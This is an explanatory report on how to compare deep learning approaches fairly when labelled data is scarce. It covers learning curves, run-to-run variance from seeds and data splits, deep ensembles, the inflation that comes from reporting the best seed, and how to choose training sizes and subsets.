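# Comparing deep learning models fairly when training data is limited: learning curves, repeated runs and deep ensembles

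## Learning curves, training runs and deep ensembles

Deep learning fits neural networks to data. A neural network is a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding weights that make its outputs useful. To compare two ways of building a network, researchers usually train one network each way, score both on examples kept out of training, and prefer the higher score. With only a few hundred labelled examples, this is unreliable because the scores depend on which examples were used for training and on random choices during training. These effects are sometimes larger than the gap between the two methods, so repeating the comparison can produce a different winner. The remedy is to train each candidate many times at several training-set sizes and compare the average scores.

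The candidates are approaches, meaning complete recipes for producing a model: the architecture, any pretraining (earlier training on other data), the augmentation (random changes, such as flips and crops, that add variety to the training examples), the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the procedure that tunes the remaining settings. Tuning is part of the recipe because nobody uses an untuned network. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) also includes the search for good settings in what it scores, provided the search uses only the training data.

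### Training and testing a network

Suppose the task is to sort skin photographs into benign moles, melanomas and everything else. In supervised training, each example is a photograph paired with a dermatologist's label. The optimiser takes a small batch of photographs, measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a run may take dozens of epochs.

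Researchers split their labelled examples into three sets. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights using the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions about training, such as how large the weight adjustments should be and at which epoch to stop. They should use the test set only for the final score, because picking the best of many candidates on a set of examples partly selects for luck on those examples.

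Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, compared model families on 26 molecular prediction tasks using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is held out in turn for scoring while the models train on the other four. They set aside no validation data. For the neural networks, their main tables report the best score reached on the held-out fifth at any epoch, which amounts to choosing the stopping point on the test data. When they averaged the last three epochs instead, the graph networks and pretrained sequence models came first in fewer comparisons.

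Training is also random. The initial weights are random, the optimiser processes the examples in shuffled order, augmentation flips some photographs at random, and dropout, which is commonly used to keep a model from memorising the training data, switches off random units at each step. A pseudo-random number generator produces this randomness, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. A training run is one execution of an approach with one seed on one training subset, which is n examples drawn from the pool of labelled training examples.

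Training runs with the same seed can still give slightly different results, because rounding in the arithmetic can differ from run to run. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure this variation. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) deliberately perturbed the arithmetic while training FastSurfer, a network that maps structures in brain scans. Changing only the seed produced a similar pattern of variation across brain regions, so varying the seed is an easy way to study the arbitrary part of training.

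### Accuracy, negative log-likelihood and CRPS

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the network's most probable class is correct, regardless of how confident the network is. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes confidence into account. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over the test examples, and lower values are better. For a single example, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives an NLL of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

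Where the target is a number, such as a melting point, a network can predict a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares that distribution with the value y that was observed:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so the score has the same units as the target. Lower is again better.

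Any of these scores, averaged over a test set, is one draw from a distribution rather than a fixed property of the approach. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that the reported mean CRPS depends on which training set the researchers sampled and on the randomness of training. They drew 50 separate training sets at each size from 10 to 2,000 examples.

### Two curves that share a name

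A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples n. Practitioners often use the same name for the plot of error against epochs that they watch while a network trains. Frank Rosenblatt used "learning curve" in this second sense in his 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network. Viering and Loog (2021) trace this history in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and call the plot over epochs a training curve, as this report does.

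Training curves and learning curves can look alike, but they answer different questions. Mohr and van Rijn (2022) stress in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* that the number of examples on a training curve stays fixed however long training lasts, so the curve shows how much an approach can learn from that data. A learning curve shows how performance would change with more data. Training on 200 photographs for 50 epochs gives one training curve. A learning curve requires training from scratch on, for example, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 photographs, with each run supplying a single point.

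Training once at each training set size gives a jagged line, which Viering and Loog call an individual learning curve. They reserve "learning curve" for the average over many training sets of each size.

### What a comparison should estimate

The height of the averaged curve at a given n is the expected performance at size n, and it is the quantity that a fair comparison of approaches estimates. Draw a fresh training set D of n examples, pick a fresh seed s, train approach A, and score the resulting network on an unlimited supply of new cases. Repeat without end and average:

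P_A(n) = E_D E_s [ score of A(D, s) ]

E_D is the average over training sets and E_s is the average over seeds. Eve and colleagues define the target of benchmarking in the same way. Nobody can compute this target exactly from finite data, but training on several subsets with several seeds gives an estimate.

Which of two approaches performs better can depend on the training size n, so a comparison needs to state it. Eve and colleagues trained several image classifiers to detect tumour tissue in lymph-node scans, with 50 repetitions of 20 data splits at each size, and tested every network on about 245,000 further images. With 24 labelled images for training and validation together, the DenseNet121 architecture beat MobileNetV2 by 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. With 240 images, MobileNetV2 was ahead by 0.9 points, and with 640 the two were statistically indistinguishable.

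*Learning Curves with Little Data*, a doctoral thesis (Turan, 2026), finds that performance across training subsets is often skewed and heavy-tailed, so the mean alone can be a poor basis for choosing a model for some problems. A few failed runs can pull the mean well away from the result of a typical run.

Expected performance suits a developer who is choosing a recipe and will run it again, say to train a separate model for each of twenty clinics on about 300 local cases. A hospital about to install one finished model needs the score of that model, A(D, s) for the D and s that produced it, rather than an average over networks it will never run. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* that this matters in medicine because a physician will treat a positive result differently if 20% of such results are correct than if 1% are.

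The usual tools are more useful to the developer than to the hospital. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that in ordinary linear regression, given the input features, the cross-validation result is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the data at hand. The result instead tracks the average error over other training sets of the same size. The proof covers only ordinary linear regression, though earlier work had already noticed more generally that cross-validation results are weakly related to the fitted model's true error. The hospital therefore needs to score the finished model on fresh cases with reliable labels.

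### Deep ensembles

When a team deploys several networks together, the relevant performance is that of the group. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of M networks trained with the same recipe on the same data but with different seeds. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* to get trustworthy probabilities from networks, with M = 5 as the default. They also tried training each member on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement, but performance dropped. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random initial weights and shuffled data already made the members different enough.

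For classification, the prediction step averages the probabilities class by class. Take three networks and one of the skin photographs:

| | Benign mole | Melanoma | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Member 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Two of the three members predict "benign mole", but the ensemble predicts melanoma because it averages the members' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote, and member 2 is far more confident than the others.

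If a biopsy shows melanoma, one of the three members was right and so was the ensemble. The members' NLLs are 1.20, 0.36 and 1.05, which average 0.87, and the ensemble's is 0.80. If the biopsy shows a benign mole, two members were right and the ensemble was wrong, but the ensemble's NLL of 0.96 is still better than the members' average of 1.03. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging the members' probabilities never gives a worse NLL than the members have on average, but it can give lower accuracy than they have on average.

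An ensemble's score is a different quantity from the average score of its members, so a results table that compares an ensemble of one approach with single networks of another is unfair. When the target is a number, each member predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. That second term reflects the random seed but not the draw of training data, a limitation that *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) makes explicit.

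### Where the variation comes from

Suppose an approach trained on 200 photographs reaches an accuracy of 81%. Retraining it on another 200 from the pool changes the accuracy, perhaps because the new subset contains fewer melanomas. The variance from this source is the data-driven variance, σ_D². Retraining on the original 200 with only the seed changed also changes the accuracy, and the variance from this source is the training-driven variance, σ_T². Even if the trained network stays the same, its measured accuracy changes when it is tested on a new test set, which is test-set noise.

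Each source of variation needs its own repetition. Deep networks are often trained with several seeds on one fixed split, which averages out much of the randomness of training but not the effect of which examples landed in the test set. Eve and colleagues note that such repeats are useless for a method with no internal randomness.

An experiment that covers the first two sources uses K training subsets at each size and S seeds per subset. With K = 5, S = 3 and six training sizes, this takes 90 runs for each approach, before any tuning. Scoring ensembles of M members also requires at least M seeds on the same subset, so ensembles of five would raise S from 3 to 5 and the number of runs to 150.

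### Why scarce data makes this acute

All three sources tend to have a larger effect when labels are few. Each example has more influence in a subset of 100 than in one of 100,000, and the test examples must come from the same small supply. Small datasets are also common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples.

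Test sets in medical imaging are often small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Among the classification papers that used a test set, the median size was 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer. The median difference in accuracy between methods was 0.01. The binomial distribution approximates test-set noise in accuracy well, as Bouthillier and colleagues checked on three tasks, so a network that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 0.018 on 500 images and 0.04 on 98. Two networks scored on the same images share part of that noise, which makes the comparison more precise, but a gap of 0.01 is still small relative to the noise.

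Training data is also scarce in materials science. Matbench, a standard suite of prediction tasks, includes one on the energy needed to peel apart layered materials, with 636 samples. Each of its five-fold splits leaves about 509 for training and 127 for testing. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *In Context Learning Foundation Models for Materials Property Prediction with Small Datasets*, say that datasets of this size lead to overfitting, where a flexible network fits the noise in its examples along with the pattern.

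Drug discovery often works with a few hundred to a few thousand labelled compounds per laboratory test, and at that scale no approach is the settled choice in practice. Across the 156 comparisons in Guo and Ding's benchmark, classical methods such as random forests on chemical fingerprints came first in 47.4%, pretrained sequence models in 28.8% and graph networks in 21.8%. Guo and Ding add that small differences between individual models should not be treated as decisive.

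## How a single training run can mislead

Suppose approach A has an expected accuracy of 81% with 200 training examples and approach B has 80%. For each approach, accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A team trains each approach once and adopts whichever scores higher.

The gap the team sees is A's score minus B's, and both scores are random. Variances of independent quantities add, so the gap has a variance of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, or a standard deviation of 2.12 points, around an average of 1 point. The team adopts B, the worse approach, whenever the gap is below zero. Zero is 1/2.12 = 0.47 standard deviations below the average, and a normal distribution has 32% of its area below that point, so the team picks the worse approach about one time in three.

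If the team trains each approach five times and compares the averages, the variance of the gap falls to 4.5/5 = 0.9 and its standard deviation to 0.95. Zero now lies 1.05 standard deviations below the average, and the order comes out wrong about 15% of the time. In general,

P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ√R / (σ√2))

Here Δ is the true gap, σ is the standard deviation of a single run, R is the number of runs per approach, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. In this example, getting the error under 5% takes 13 runs of each approach, or 49 if the true gap is only half a point.

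A single run also distorts the size of the gap. A's real advantage is 1 point, but with one run each, A leads by 2 points or more in 32% of comparisons, and B leads by 2 points or more in 8%.

How far runs scatter depends heavily on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), language models were unstable on some tasks and steady on others across five seeds. (Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a new task.) The variance in accuracy was 18.22 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.07 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds on chrF++, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference. Putting these figures into the formula, with a true gap of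 1 point, gives:

| Setting | Standard deviation of one run | Wrong order, one run each | Wrong order, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.5 | 32% | 15% |
| RTE | 4.3 | 43% | 36% |
| Romanized Nepali | 0.62–0.97 | 13–23% | 0.5–5% |
| QQP | 0.26 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

On RTE, comparing models using one run each is barely more reliable than chance. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* suggests that results on tasks such as QQP vary less across seeds because the datasets are larger or the decision boundaries are simpler. Standard deviations estimated from five or fewer seeds are imprecise, so those in the table are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

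### Variance peaks at intermediate training sizes

σ can change sharply with the training size, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of an approach. Zhan and colleagues ran their 50 repetitions per size with small networks on six regression datasets, and scored every network on a fixed test set holding 30% of the data. They compared four ways of predicting a distribution. The first is a single network that outputs a mean and a variance for each input, and the second is a deep ensemble of five such networks. The third, MC dropout, leaves dropout on at prediction time and combines 50 passes through one network. The fourth, Bayes by Backprop, learns a distribution over each weight.

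The variance of the CRPS mostly shrank smoothly as the training set grew for MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop, but for single networks and deep ensembles it peaked at intermediate sizes on three of the datasets. On Kin8nm, a robot arm dataset, the standard deviation of a single network's CRPS rose from 0.05 at 50 examples to 0.34 at 500, then fell to 0.01 at 1,000. The average CRPS also worsened, from 0.62 at 100 examples to 0.83 at 500, then improved to 0.27 at 1,000.

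To find out what a one-run report would be worth, Zhan and colleagues repeatedly picked one of the 50 runs at random and compared it with the average of all 50. These are the results at the worst training size for each method, where the relative error is the root-mean-square distance from the average, as a percentage of the average:

| Dataset | Method | Worst size | Relative error of one run | Chance of landing within 10% of the average |
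|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | Single network | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Kin8nm | MC dropout | 10 | 9.7% | 72.1% |
| Seoul Bike | Single network | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Seoul Bike | MC dropout | 30 | 16.7% | 65.8% |
| Tetouan | Single network | 20 | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Tetouan | MC dropout | 10 | 18.1% | 36.2% |

The 93.6% relative error for Seoul Bike, a dataset on bicycle rentals, does not match the paper's appendix. Relative error here is the standard deviation divided by the average. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.48 and an average of 0.95 at that size, which makes about 50%. The same calculation roughly reproduces the figures for Kin8nm and Tetouan, a dataset on a city's power consumption. The percentages in the last column are also imprecise because they come from only 50 runs. The 5.9% amounts to three runs and the 14.0% to seven, and three runs out of 50 are compatible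 with a true chance anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even if the lower figure for Seoul Bike is correct, a single run is a poor guide at these sizes.

The 0.0% for Tetouan is probably due to failed runs that pulled the average away from typical results. If the scores were normally distributed, about one run in ten would have landed within 10% of the average.

Even with 50 repetitions, a peak in a learning curve could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues redrew the Kin8nm curves with 20, 30 and 50 repetitions, and the peak stayed at 500 examples each time. This is reassuring, but less so if the smaller counts are subsets of the same 50 runs, because a few very bad runs could then affect all three curves. Zhan and colleagues sensibly advise concentrating repetitions at the training sizes with the highest variance, but a team has to repeat some runs at every size to learn which sizes those are.

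Much of the instability seems to come from the training objective. A network that predicts a mean μ and a variance v usually trains on the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is

½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

up to a constant. The correction that training applies to μ is proportional to (y − μ)/v. When the predicted mean is poor, the network can lower its loss by raising v, and a large v then weakens the correction to the mean, so a bad run can stay bad. An alternative objective called β-NLL reduces this effect. With β = 0.5, the correction shrinks with √v instead of v.

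On Kin8nm, switching to β-NLL removed the peak. Zhan and colleagues measured regularity by how well a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes) fits the variance across training sizes. With β-NLL, the R² of that fit rose from 0.158 to 0.950 on Kin8nm, from 0.530 to 0.976 on Seoul Bike and from 0.825 to 0.989 on Tetouan. Training four times longer helped only partly, as did restarting five or ten times and keeping the run with the best validation CRPS. No peaks appeared on four binary classification datasets, scored by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The worst figures therefore come from networks with a variance output and the standard objective, and ordinary classifiers are unlikely to show errors of 40%.

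Zhan and colleagues drew a new training subset and a new seed for every repetition, so their variance combines both sources and the results don't show whether an unlucky subset or an unlucky seed caused the bad runs. This matters to a team that plans to train on one small dataset with several seeds, because more seeds would not help if the subset were at fault. Averaging five seeds on one subset lowered the worst relative error only from 40.4% to 28.7% on Kin8nm and from 93.6% to 91.4% on Seoul Bike, and the error rose slightly on Tetouan. Averaging should have reduced the error more if independent bad luck with seeds were the cause, which hints that the subsets were at fault. This evidence is weak, however, because the ensemble members also share the faulty objective.

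### The case that seeds hardly matter

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, makes the best-supported case that run-to-run variation matters little. He trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. He trained it 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed.

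After 64 epochs the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To see whether the best networks were really better or just lucky, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. The single best network on the first half did not beat the average on the second.

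He explains this by treating each test image as a coin flip. Every network gets the easy images right, but whether a network gets an ambiguous one right depends on its seed. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. When errors are independent, a lucky network has got more of these particular images right by chance and has no advantage on new ones.

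Jordan then estimated how much true accuracy varies, meaning accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar images. If ε_i is the share of networks that misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent, test accuracy would have a variance of (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i), where n is here the number of test images. Subtracting this from the observed variance, with a correction factor of n/(n − 1), gives the variance in true accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points for test accuracy and 0.033 for true accuracy, so the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller.

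For someone who needs one good classifier, this means any seed will do. Comparing approaches by single runs is still unreliable, because the coin flips still affect the score. For two-class problems, Jordan derives a simple approximation: if true accuracy barely varies, the variance of the test score across seeds is the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. The approximation closely fitted results on 511 two-class tasks. A classifier with 20% error and 450 test examples would have a standard deviation of √(0.2/900), or 1.5 points, as in the worked example above. The team in that example could pick the wrong approach a third of the time even if every network from a given approach were equally good. A larger test set or averaging over more seeds would fix that problem.

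Jordan also found conditions in which networks from the same recipe really do differ in quality:

- **Short training.** After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, nearly as large as the 0.56 observed on the test set.
- **Unstable fine-tuning.** He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task with a few thousand training pairs. For the smaller BERT-Base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set and 0.21 in true accuracy. For BERT-Large it was 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the variation was real.
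- **Distribution shift.** Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, true accuracy varied at least six times as much on three test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images.

### Whether the result holds with scarce data

Jordan varied only the seed, and his main experiments used full-size datasets. He also trained on 20% of CIFAR-10, but that is still 10,000 images, and every run used the same ones. His result therefore excludes variance from the choice of data, which Bouthillier and colleagues measured separately from the effect of the seed. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) concludes that the data split is the most important source of randomness, although few papers examine it.

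The Zhan study does include small training sets, and chance in the test set cannot explain its peaks. The Kin8nm and Seoul Bike test sets hold about 2,500 examples each and stayed the same throughout, so a score that varies by 40% of its average reflects networks that differ in quality. It is unclear how much of this variation the seed alone would produce.

Newer studies of fine-tuning with little data hold the training data fixed, which makes them closer to Jordan's setting. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three runs that differed only in their seed, with the same data, settings and number of training steps. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance, the usual allowance for a finite test set. If errors on different test examples were independent, the variance between runs could not exceed the sampling variance, because the average of ε_i(1 − ε_i)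 is never larger than p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. With only three seeds, though, the ratio would be 2 or more about 14% of the time even if the two variances were equal.

In the Nepali study, too, scores varied more between seeds than test-set noise would suggest. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 chrF++ points, while the 95% interval for a single run's score was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5 points. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses a few examples to adapt models that link images and text. Over its eight datasets, the standard deviation across three seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. Test-set noise should produce the largest spread on the smallest test sets, but the spread was smallest for the dataset with 34 test images and one of the largest for the dataset with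 500. Each of these estimates is imprecise, but they all indicate that fine-tuning with scarce data can produce networks with real differences in quality.

The effect of a seed also depends on the measure used. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) repeated the two-halves test on certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change to the input alters the prediction. They trained ten networks on each of two image datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.966. On images of frost on Mars, the lowest correlation was 0.311, which is too low to distinguish from zero with only ten networks. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines image generators using FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group.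 Retraining with a new seed changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same network. Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10 may be worthless because of how classification accuracy behaves, so other scores need their own check.

Settling the question for small classification datasets would require repeating Jordan's experiment with a few hundred training examples, using hundreds of seeds on each of several subsets and a test set large enough to split.

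### Reporting the best of several seeds

When scores vary from run to run, a researcher can train the same model several times and report the best score, which improves the result without improving the method. Pecher and colleagues, who reviewed 415 papers on randomness in learning from few labels, warn that this can create an illusion of progress, even unintentionally. Of those papers, 254 only acknowledged the problem. They also cite work in which the best of many fine-tuning runs of BERT outperformed newer models that were supposed to have replaced it.

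Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a model's score by a predictable amount. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these gaps are 1.7, 2.3 and 3.8 points. In the worked example, if the team behind B reports its best of five runs and the team behind A reports a single run, B scores higher about 66% of the time although it is worse.

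Giving both sides five attempts and comparing the best scores is fairer, but it favors unstable approaches. An approach that averages 81% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points has an expected best score of 81.6%. That is slightly below the 81.7% expected from an approach that averages 80% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so comparing best scores would tend to reverse the ranking given by the means.

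Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the mean inflates results more on small datasets. For classical models on tabular data, it raised the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.060 with 500 and 0.005 with 10,000. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact values, because the figures above 2,000 rows come from a different group of datasets, and a separate experiment with ten seeds found an inflation of 0.016 for random forests, against 0.045 in the main one. Roth also found that changing the random forest's seed reversed its ranking against logistic regression in 10.4% of cases.

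Statistical tests do not protect against selected seeds, because they assume the runs are a fair sample. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a simulation of "seed hacking" with 500 runs of a single method. Each trial draws ten runs at random and presents the best three as a new method, so any improvement a test detects is false. If scores are normally distributed, the best three runs average 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean.

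Selecting a seed on validation data is legitimate because the test set is not used in the choice. Whether it helps depends on how much of the variation in validation scores reflects real differences in model quality. If validation scores have standard deviation σ_obs and true quality has standard deviation σ_true, picking the best of ten runs improves true quality by about 1.54 × σ_true²/σ_obs. With Jordan's test-set figures as a stand-in for validation scores, this gives 0.09 points for BERT-Base and about 3 points for BERT-Large. Jordan's measurements for BERT-Base match this estimate, since the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The estimate for BERT-Large is rougher because failed runs probably skew its scores.

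*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similarly small gain for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data, instead of the median seed, lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average and by 0.003 in the median case. The difference between the best architecture and a simple one was 0.039. The best seed on the test set often looked much better than the one chosen on validation data, so reporting the best test result would have exaggerated the gain.

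*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) suggests tuning the seed by trying at least 30 and keeping one that combines high validation accuracy with behaviour typical of the recipe. When data is scarce, the validation set is also small, so σ_obs is large and the choice of seed depends mostly on noise. A team that still tunes the seed should count the search as part of its method. A fair comparison then gives the competing method the same 30 attempts and tests the network kept from each search on the test set. It also repeats both searches on several training subsets, because one subset gives only one sample of each method's performance.

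## Choosing the training sizes, the subsets and the test set

Before training any models, a team has to decide how large the training subsets should be, how to draw them and which examples to keep for testing. Suppose it has 1,340 labelled skin photographs, each from a different patient. It sets aside 500 for testing, and the other 840 form the pool from which it draws the training subsets.

### Training sizes

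The training sizes should include the one at which people will use the winning approach. If twenty clinics will each train on about 300 of their own cases, the experiment needs a point at 300, with others on both sides to check whether the ranking holds nearby. Results at a distant size are a poor substitute because the ranking can change. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, trained 14 image classifiers on 1,800 plant photographs and again on 90,000. DenseNet169 ranked first with 1,800 photographs and fifth with 90,000, while ResNet101 rose from third to first.

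Training sizes should grow by a constant factor, usually two, rather than by a constant amount, because 50 extra examples help a network trained on 50 far more than one trained on 800. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, observe that over a limited range most curves are close to a straight line when plotted against 1/√n. On that line, going from 50 to 100 examples removes 29% of the error that more data could remove, while going from 800 to 850 removes 3%. Doubling also takes little compute. If every run lasts the same number of epochs, its compute is proportional to n. The sizes 50, 100, 200 and 400 add up to 750 examples per epoch, so running all four takes less than twice the compute of the largest alone. Ten equally spaced sizes from 40 to 400 add up to 2,200.

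Training sizes close together also produce differences too small to distinguish from noise. *Correcting stellar contamination in transmission spectroscopy with contemporaneous monitoring* (2026) trains a network to correct measurements of a planet's atmosphere for contamination from its star. The researchers used 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their simulated training data, with three random initialisations at each size. Going from 75% to 100% reduced the average error from 16.94 to 16.50 parts per million, a gain about equal to the spread between runs.

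Studies differ widely in how many training sizes they use. *SpiderNets* (2025), on networks that predict how frightening people find pictures of spiders, used seven sizes with 15 repetitions. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) used 50 sizes with 100 draws each. That means fitting 5,000 models, which is practical only if each one trains in seconds. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that four runs may be enough, one each on the full training set, a half, a quarter and an eighth.

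They tested this by simulating one result at each of four sizes from the averages and standard deviations they had measured, then fitting a curve, and they repeated the process 100 times. The estimated error at the largest size and the slope of the curve there were stable, but the predicted error with unlimited data varied widely. The simulated task, scene recognition, has 365 classes, so even the smallest size of 50 photographs per class meant 18,250 photographs, and results from runs on 50 photographs in total would vary much more.

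Performance at small training sizes is also hard to predict from results at larger ones, so a team that cares about very small training sets has to train on them. On another image task, Hoiem and colleagues predicted performance at each size from the results at the other sizes. The typical error was 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points for 50 to 400 images per class, but 2.4 points for 25.

Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, tested how few sizes give a stable curve for inertial sensors, the motion sensors in phones and wearables. They took six public datasets covering 142 people, where the task is to recognise an activity or the position of the phone, and trained one architecture at ten equally spaced sizes. They fitted the curve

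accuracy = a log n + b

to the first two sizes, then to the first three, and so on, and measured how far each curve lay on average from a reference curve fitted to nearly the whole range. On tasks with many classes, four of the six datasets came within 5% of the reference after about four sizes, and all six came within 2% after nine. On two-class versions of the tasks, four datasets came within 2% after four sizes and all came within 1% after nine.

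In their tables, the deviation is exactly zero at ten sizes, so the reference is the ten-size curve. A nine-size curve shares nine of those ten points, so the result for nine sizes is almost automatic. The result for four sizes is more informative, but it fails badly on the other two datasets. On PAMAP2, which has 18 activities, the four-size curve predicts 105% accuracy at the largest size, where the ten-size curve predicts 87%.

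A tolerance of 5% is also loose for comparing approaches. At 80% accuracy it allows an error of 4 points, while the median gap between methods in the medical imaging papers was 1 point. Four sizes may be enough to plan how much data to collect, but a comparison should rely on the sizes at which the team trained networks. Kruzel and Klein's training sets were also larger than those in most studies of scarce data, although their exact size is unclear. They describe sizes of up to 350,000 one-second windows of movement, but their shortest dataset is long enough for only about 13,000 such windows, so the figures probably count individual sensor readings.

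A short list of training sizes can also miss a peak. Zhan and colleagues found that variance on the robot arm data peaked at 500 examples and had fallen sharply by 1,000, so a study that trained at 50, 250 and 1,000 might have found nothing unusual. Partly for this reason, *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves, uses four times as many sizes as its predecessor. For networks, five to seven sizes is a reasonable start, with another added wherever the variation between runs rises sharply.

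### Drawing the subsets

A team can draw its subset of 100 training examples independently of its subset of 50, or it can nest the subsets by adding 50 new examples to the first 50. Nesting imitates a dataset that grows as cases arrive. It also makes the measured change from 50 to 100 less noisy, because the two subsets share 50 examples. However, an unrepresentative first 50 affects every larger subset built on them, so the curve can be smooth but wrong. Starting each of the K repetitions from a fresh shuffle of the pool solves most of this problem, because the repetitions then start with different examples. Errors at neighbouring sizes remain correlated, so a curve fit that treats them as independent will give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

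Stratified subsets keep the class proportions of the pool. If 10% of the 840 photographs are melanomas, about 7% of random subsets of 25 contain no melanoma, whereas a stratified subset always contains two or three. Viering and Loog note that researchers often stratify to reduce variance. Stratifying is right if the eventual users will control the mix of cases they collect. A clinic that trains on its next 50 patients can't do this, so variation in the mix is part of its data-driven variance. Some studies, including those by Hoiem and Didyk, instead draw equal numbers from every class. This suits balanced benchmarks, but a network trained on as many melanomas as moles will tend to predict melanoma too often in a clinic where melanomas are rare.

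Subsets should contain no repeated examples. Drawing 500 times with replacement from 840 photographs gives only about 377 different ones, so the result belongs at a smaller training size on the learning curve. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2012) suggests that duplicates add less to training than the first copy. Copies of the same photograph can also end up in both the training and validation sets.

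Where several examples come from one patient, the team should sample whole patients rather than individual examples. Beleites and colleagues classified blood and tumour cells from about 2,550 spectra, which record how each cell scatters laser light. The blood cells came from five donors and the tumour cells from five culture batches. When they split the data by spectrum, the classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one breast cancer line. When they split it by donor and batch, it recognised 31%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. The classifier had probably learned to recognise batches, and splitting by spectrum had put spectra from each batch in both the training and test sets.

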